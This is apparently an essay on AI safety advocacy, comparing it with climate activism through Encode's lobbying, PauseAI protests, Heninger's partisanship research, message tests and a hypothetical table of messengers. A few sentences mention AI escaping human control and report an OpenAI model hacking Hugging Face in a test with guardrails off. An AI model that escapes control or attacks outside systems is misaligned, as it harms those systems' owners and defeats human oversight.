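In 2023 Politico called Sneha Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI". Both started campaigning at 15, Revanur by founding Encode Justice in 2020 to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms estimating whether a defendant was likely to flee or commit another crime. Voters rejected the measure. The group, now called Encode, later took up the risks of the most powerful AI models as well.

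Unlike Thunberg, Encode drafts and lobbies for particular laws. It co-sponsored the California bill that Hinton and Bengio endorsed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It then sponsored a milder bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. That law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

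This is a more direct influence on policy than any that researchers have attributed to the German school strikes, though Encode's share of the credit is uncertain. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, Newsom asked a panel of experts for recommendations after vetoing the first, and Anthropic endorsed the second. A state bill can also pass without most voters hearing who lobbied for it. Revanur is far less famous than Thunberg, and her fame may have mattered less than her organization's lawyers and allies.

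Encode supported Musk's attempt in court to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed it for information about its links to Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. OpenAI said it wanted to find out who was behind its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who was supporting its opponent in a lawsuit, but answering a subpoena takes a much larger share of a small nonprofit's time and money than of a large company's.

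### Protest groups

Protests about AI risk have drawn far fewer people than the school strikes. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, began with a small demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024 it coordinated protests in 13 countries, and about 20 people came to the one in London. About 60 came to a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a few hundred joined a march past AI companies' offices in the city in February 2026.

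PauseAI keeps its protests legal, writes to politicians, and asks for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Its June 2025 protest made a narrower complaint, that Google had released a model without the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint. Sixty protesters were too few to threaten any politician's seat, but Google's broken promise gave politicians a specific complaint they could support.

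A separate American group, Stop AI, prefers civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and others did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. One person can get press coverage with a hunger strike, so the tactic suits a movement with few members, much as blocking roads suited Last Generation in Germany.

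The German studies are a poor guide to what AI protests could achieve. Thousands of school strikes raised the Green vote only slightly, probably mainly through the strikers' parents. AI protesters are mostly adults, no large party supports their cause as the Greens supported the strikers', and their crowds are too small for any effect to show up in election results.

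## How far the comparison between climate and AI holds

Some AI campaigners come from the climate movement. Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI's American branch, began his career in environmental policy. He told the AI news site Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate change had split Americans by party and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". Some writers doubt that a movement can grow large without splitting people by party, or that AI is enough like climate change for the history of climate advocacy to be a guide.

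### Alliances with both parties

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks environmentalists could have prevented the partisan split. In his 2024 report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, which he summarizes in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he argues that climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. A few badly designed proposals then helped fossil fuel companies ally with Republican politicians. These included a 1993 energy tax, which did not target greenhouse gases and exempted favored industries, and the Kyoto Protocol, which the Senate had rejected in advance.

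In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger uses this history to advise other movements. He recommends that they look for allies in both parties and keep looking after the parties begin to divide. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate skepticism, so environmentalists still had time to win influence at the others. He also advises movements to stay silent on unrelated subjects, keep factual claims separate from policy demands, and avoid proposing flawed bills that lose. He suggests that Al Gore might have made his film less divisive by working with a Republican who favored climate policy, such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

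That may be too optimistic, because a partner from the other party may not stay, as Gore found with Newt Gingrich.

Heninger also tries to show that the partisan split did harm. According to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, more than 70% of each party's supporters wanted the government to spend more on the environment in 1990. Over the next twenty years, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support hardly changed. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s, and presidents of different parties have since joined and abandoned the same climate agreements.

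His count covers laws on pollution, waste, endangered species and similar subjects, so the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, doesn't clearly belong in it. Congress passed the act without any Republican votes. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, cites estimates of the act's cost from hundreds of billions of dollars up to a trillion. So one party can pass a very large climate law by itself. But in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits, which fits Heninger's argument that partisan victories don't last.

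In *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a reader on the forum LessWrong assessed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference and recommended rejecting it. The reviewer found no support for the claim that environmentalists had worked only with Democrats, and doubted that they could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The reviewer suggested that environmentalism became partisan because in the 1990s governments first proposed measures that would cost fossil fuel companies serious money, and those companies were powerful enough to find a party to represent them.

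These objections weaken Heninger's history more than his advice, because looking for Republican allies would have been worth trying even if the split was likely. But if the reviewer is right, AI campaigners should expect trouble as soon as a bill threatens the companies' revenue, however carefully they have behaved.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) shares Heninger's concern about spokespeople who speak on unrelated subjects. It imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth but keeps tweeting about zoning, which leads people to doubt the asteroid. It recommends that AI spokespeople keep their opinions on housing or the Middle East to themselves and cultivate champions in both parties. It also points out that climate campaigners had about as universal a message as possible, and that this did not protect them from industries that worked to make the climate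 a left-wing cause.

One reader replied that safety advocates should have joined the left, which already distrusts AI companies, and that the right mostly wants to beat China. The essayist answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam rather than a danger, and that Republicans hold power. Neither had much evidence on how much taking up a second cause hurts a spokesperson, and researchers have not yet measured this even for Greta Thunberg.

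### Deadlines, fear and everyday harms

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), an essay by someone who has spent a career getting people and businesses to care about the climate, describes what the movement got wrong. One mistake concerned the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people took it for a cliff edge, which the science never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. The essayist sees the same risk in arguments about when AI will match human abilities.

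The lesson applies only partly, because AI may really have a threshold at which the danger jumps. Second Thoughts notes that spam, job losses and crime would probably grow gradually as AI improves, but that a system could also escape human control at some unknown point.

Climate campaigners also relied too much on facts and fear, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. Constant doomsday messages made people feel helpless or deny the problem. AI campaigners may be repeating this mistake, since they tend to lead with weapons, coups and loss of control, while the public worries more about work and children.

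Message tests support that view. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that warnings about extinction did worst. It also tracked online searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest, with an index score of 100, while job losses scored 58 and extinction 14.

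Jobs did best in one test and only moderately well in the other, but extinction came last in both. Extinction can still be a useful message. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. It also reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, used a message about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. Legislators in private meetings have time to follow an argument that members of the public would skip.

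It is less clear whether people who join over an everyday harm will support limits on the most advanced systems. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, about six times the attendance at PauseAI's largest protest, and stopped a data center. But opponents of data centers are mostly worried about water, noise and power bills, and a company can satisfy them by building somewhere else.

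The essay's best example of a cause that widened is the death of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father blamed the posts that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that harm, but in her case the everyday harm and the wider danger came from the same product. Chatbots that harm children are a closer match for AI safety than data centers are, because a law on chatbots already deals with how companies test their models.

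One proposal is to copy Climate Outreach, a British charity that divides the public into groups by their values, tests which messages and speakers each group trusts, and shares the results for free. An AI version would train clinicians, scientists and religious leaders to speak to skeptical adults. The proposal's originator expects modest effects, from a few percentage points to the low teens in the groups it targets.

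### Insiders or a mass movement

Until recently, most people who worried about advanced AI tried to influence companies and officials directly. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing rules in the European Union's AI Act. But gains won this way can be lost as soon as the officials change. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and European governments later moved to delay and weaken parts of the Act.

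Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, still thinks a mass movement would make things worse. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that a movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, while good AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have a useless demand today. AI campaigners also have no figure like the number of road deaths to show supporters whether a policy is working. Without one, he expects louder causes, such as general hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

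Leicht also cites the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against restraining state AI laws. Senators believed that the public opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, was genuine. He argues that if safety groups had organized it, supporters of the restraints could have dismissed it as artificial. He prefers small organizations that speak for a specific group, as Encode does for young people.

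Supporters of a pause reply that AI will become a party issue whether or not they campaign, and that if they keep quiet, the companies will define the problem. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing outreach for the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will pass something on AI and that whoever is organized will shape it. Leading the Future, a group of political committees funded by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million. Safety advocates can't match that, so McCoy wants them to ally with people angry about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance and children. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise recommends working through unions, churches and town halls.

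In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it gave Leicht's fears some support. Transformer observes that decades of climate activism produced no comparable violence against oil executives, and suggests that organized politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. This is plausible but untested, and nobody seems to have measured whether the attack changed opinion on AI.

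American environmentalism shows that a movement can be large and bipartisan, at least for a time. Heninger points out that in the 1960s and 1970s the movement mostly fought local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and a river in Ohio that caught fire. National leaders had not told voters which side to take on these problems, so neighbors from both parties could work together. This history supports McCoy's local causes, but it does not resolve Leicht's objection that local causes may produce laws that have little to do with catastrophe.

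Campaigners may be unable to avoid polarization. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, describes a left-right split over AI as almost inevitable and warns that contests between the public and an alliance of companies and governments are slow at best.

### Where the two problems differ

Climate scientists largely agreed on the cause of warming by the time Democrats and Republicans divided over it. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a politician who wants to dismiss Geoffrey Hinton can quote other eminent researchers in the field. Agreement among researchers would help AI campaigners, but it did not prevent a partisan split over climate.

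AI campaigners have the advantage of fewer actors to influence. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that billions of people cause emissions, while a handful of companies and perhaps two dozen governments matter for advanced AI. Voters can support limits on those companies without changing how they heat their homes or travel.

This advantage may not last. Researchers at GovAI, a policy research organization, argue that controlling which systems companies build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also prepare to absorb the harm. Climate campaigners resisted the idea of adaptation for years. In 1992 Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008.

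The remedies for climate change and AI risk differ less than Hinton suggested in May 2023. He said that for climate change you could "just stop burning carbon", but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). Ending carbon use was a clear goal, but for decades nobody could reach it at an acceptable price. Second Thoughts notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. AI has an equally simple answer, to stop building more powerful systems, but in 2023 Hinton called even a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that China would not stop. He now wants the whole industry to slow down.

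Others think that researchers already know the remedies for AI too. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as saying that researchers know of about 40 steps, none of them apparently very hard, that would probably remove much of the danger of AI working against people. If so, the obstacle is political in both cases. But engineers can measure how much carbon a wind farm saves, while nobody has an agreed way to measure how much safer those steps would make a model.

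AI also promises more than fossil fuels did. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and Hinton himself argued in 2023 for continuing AI development because of its possible benefits. The difference is easy to exaggerate, since people feared losing the cheap heat and transport that fossil fuels gave them. But climate campaigners can now offer a substitute, since wind and solar power can be cheaper than coal, and a company may switch without caring about the climate. According to Second Thoughts, safe AI is unlikely ever to have the same commercial advantage over unsafe AI.

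AI's faster pace may be the difference that matters most for spokespeople. The partisan gap over warming took years to open, and climate campaigners have had almost forty years since Hansen's testimony to try different messengers. In 2023 Second Thoughts advised AI campaigners to plan for the long term because the serious risks were further off. By the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. AI campaigners now have less time to build alliances, though their opponents also have less time to organize.

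Incidents like the one at OpenAI may not change policy without campaigning. Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan changed climate policy very little. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. After the OpenAI incident, some people objected that the company had deliberately switched off the model's guardrails for the test, and the media turned to other stories.

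Writers disagree about whether AI companies' own warnings help campaigners. Second Thoughts counted them as an advantage, because campaigners do not have to prove that a danger exists. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted by Transformer, finds them suspicious. If people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, he says, "you might think that something was going wrong". De Simone complains that some safety advocates treat certain AI companies as good, a mistake he says climate campaigners learned to avoid with Exxon. The industry's warnings make it hard for its lobbyists to deny the danger outright, so they have more reason to attack particular laws.

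### One warning, two kinds of messenger

A made-up example shows how much the messenger could matter. Suppose the warning is that no company should build superintelligence until independent testers have found it safe, and that half of 1,000 Democrats and half of 1,000 Republicans already agree. In each party, 600 people hear the warning, and 300 of them agree with it.

If leaders of both parties give the warning and it persuades a third of the doubters who hear it, it gains 100 supporters in each party. If Bernie Sanders gives it alone, Democrats respond the same way, but Republicans could respond in several ways.

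| Who gives the warning | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Gap in points | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Sanders, and Republicans ignore him | 60% | 50% | 10 | 55% |
| Sanders, and one in six agreeing Republicans who hear him turns against it | 60% | 45% | 15 | 52.5% |
| Sanders, and Republican leaders answer him, so a third turn against it | 60% | 40% | 20 | 50% |

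In the second row there is no backlash, yet Sanders still persuades none of the Republicans whom a Republican leader would have persuaded. The last row resembles the Kyoto campaign of 1997, when strong partisans moved apart and national opinion hardly changed. The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because in the study of close governors' races, Republicans seemed to follow their own party's leaders more than they reacted against Democrats.

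The joint warning in the first row is the hardest to arrange while Trump resists slowing AI down. It might also be vaguer, because leaders of both parties would have to agree on the wording, and it might get less attention, because reporters prefer conflict. If only 300 people in each party heard it, agreement would rise to 55%. That is no higher than Sanders achieves when Republicans ignore him, but there would be no gap between the parties.

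### Predictions for AI

The climate studies suggest several predictions, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI.

| Climate finding | Prediction for AI | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The public divided after party leaders did | The partisan gap will widen if one party adopts limits and the other campaigns against them | Conservatives' concern has so far not followed Trump's optimism |
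| More Republicans in Congress accepting the science would reduce conservative doubt | Republican officeholders would persuade Republicans better than Hinton can | Voters may react to AI incidents directly, without waiting for a leader |
| The effects of Gore's film faded within months | A bestselling book or a famous speech will raise concern briefly | Frequent incidents could keep attention high |
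| Scientists lost little credibility by backing popular measures | Hinton and Yoshua Bengio can safely support independent testing | A complete halt may be closer to nuclear power, the one proposal that cost the fictional scientist credibility |
| German pupils probably won votes through their parents | Harm to children will reach adults who ignore extinction | No party owns the issue as the Greens owned the climate |

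The first prediction is the easiest to check. If the share of Republicans who want more regulation of AI falls from 61% in October while Sanders campaigns for his ban and Republican leaders oppose it, AI will be following the same path as climate. If the share holds through the 2028 election, either the two issues differ more than Heninger thinks or campaigners will have found enough Republicans to speak for them.
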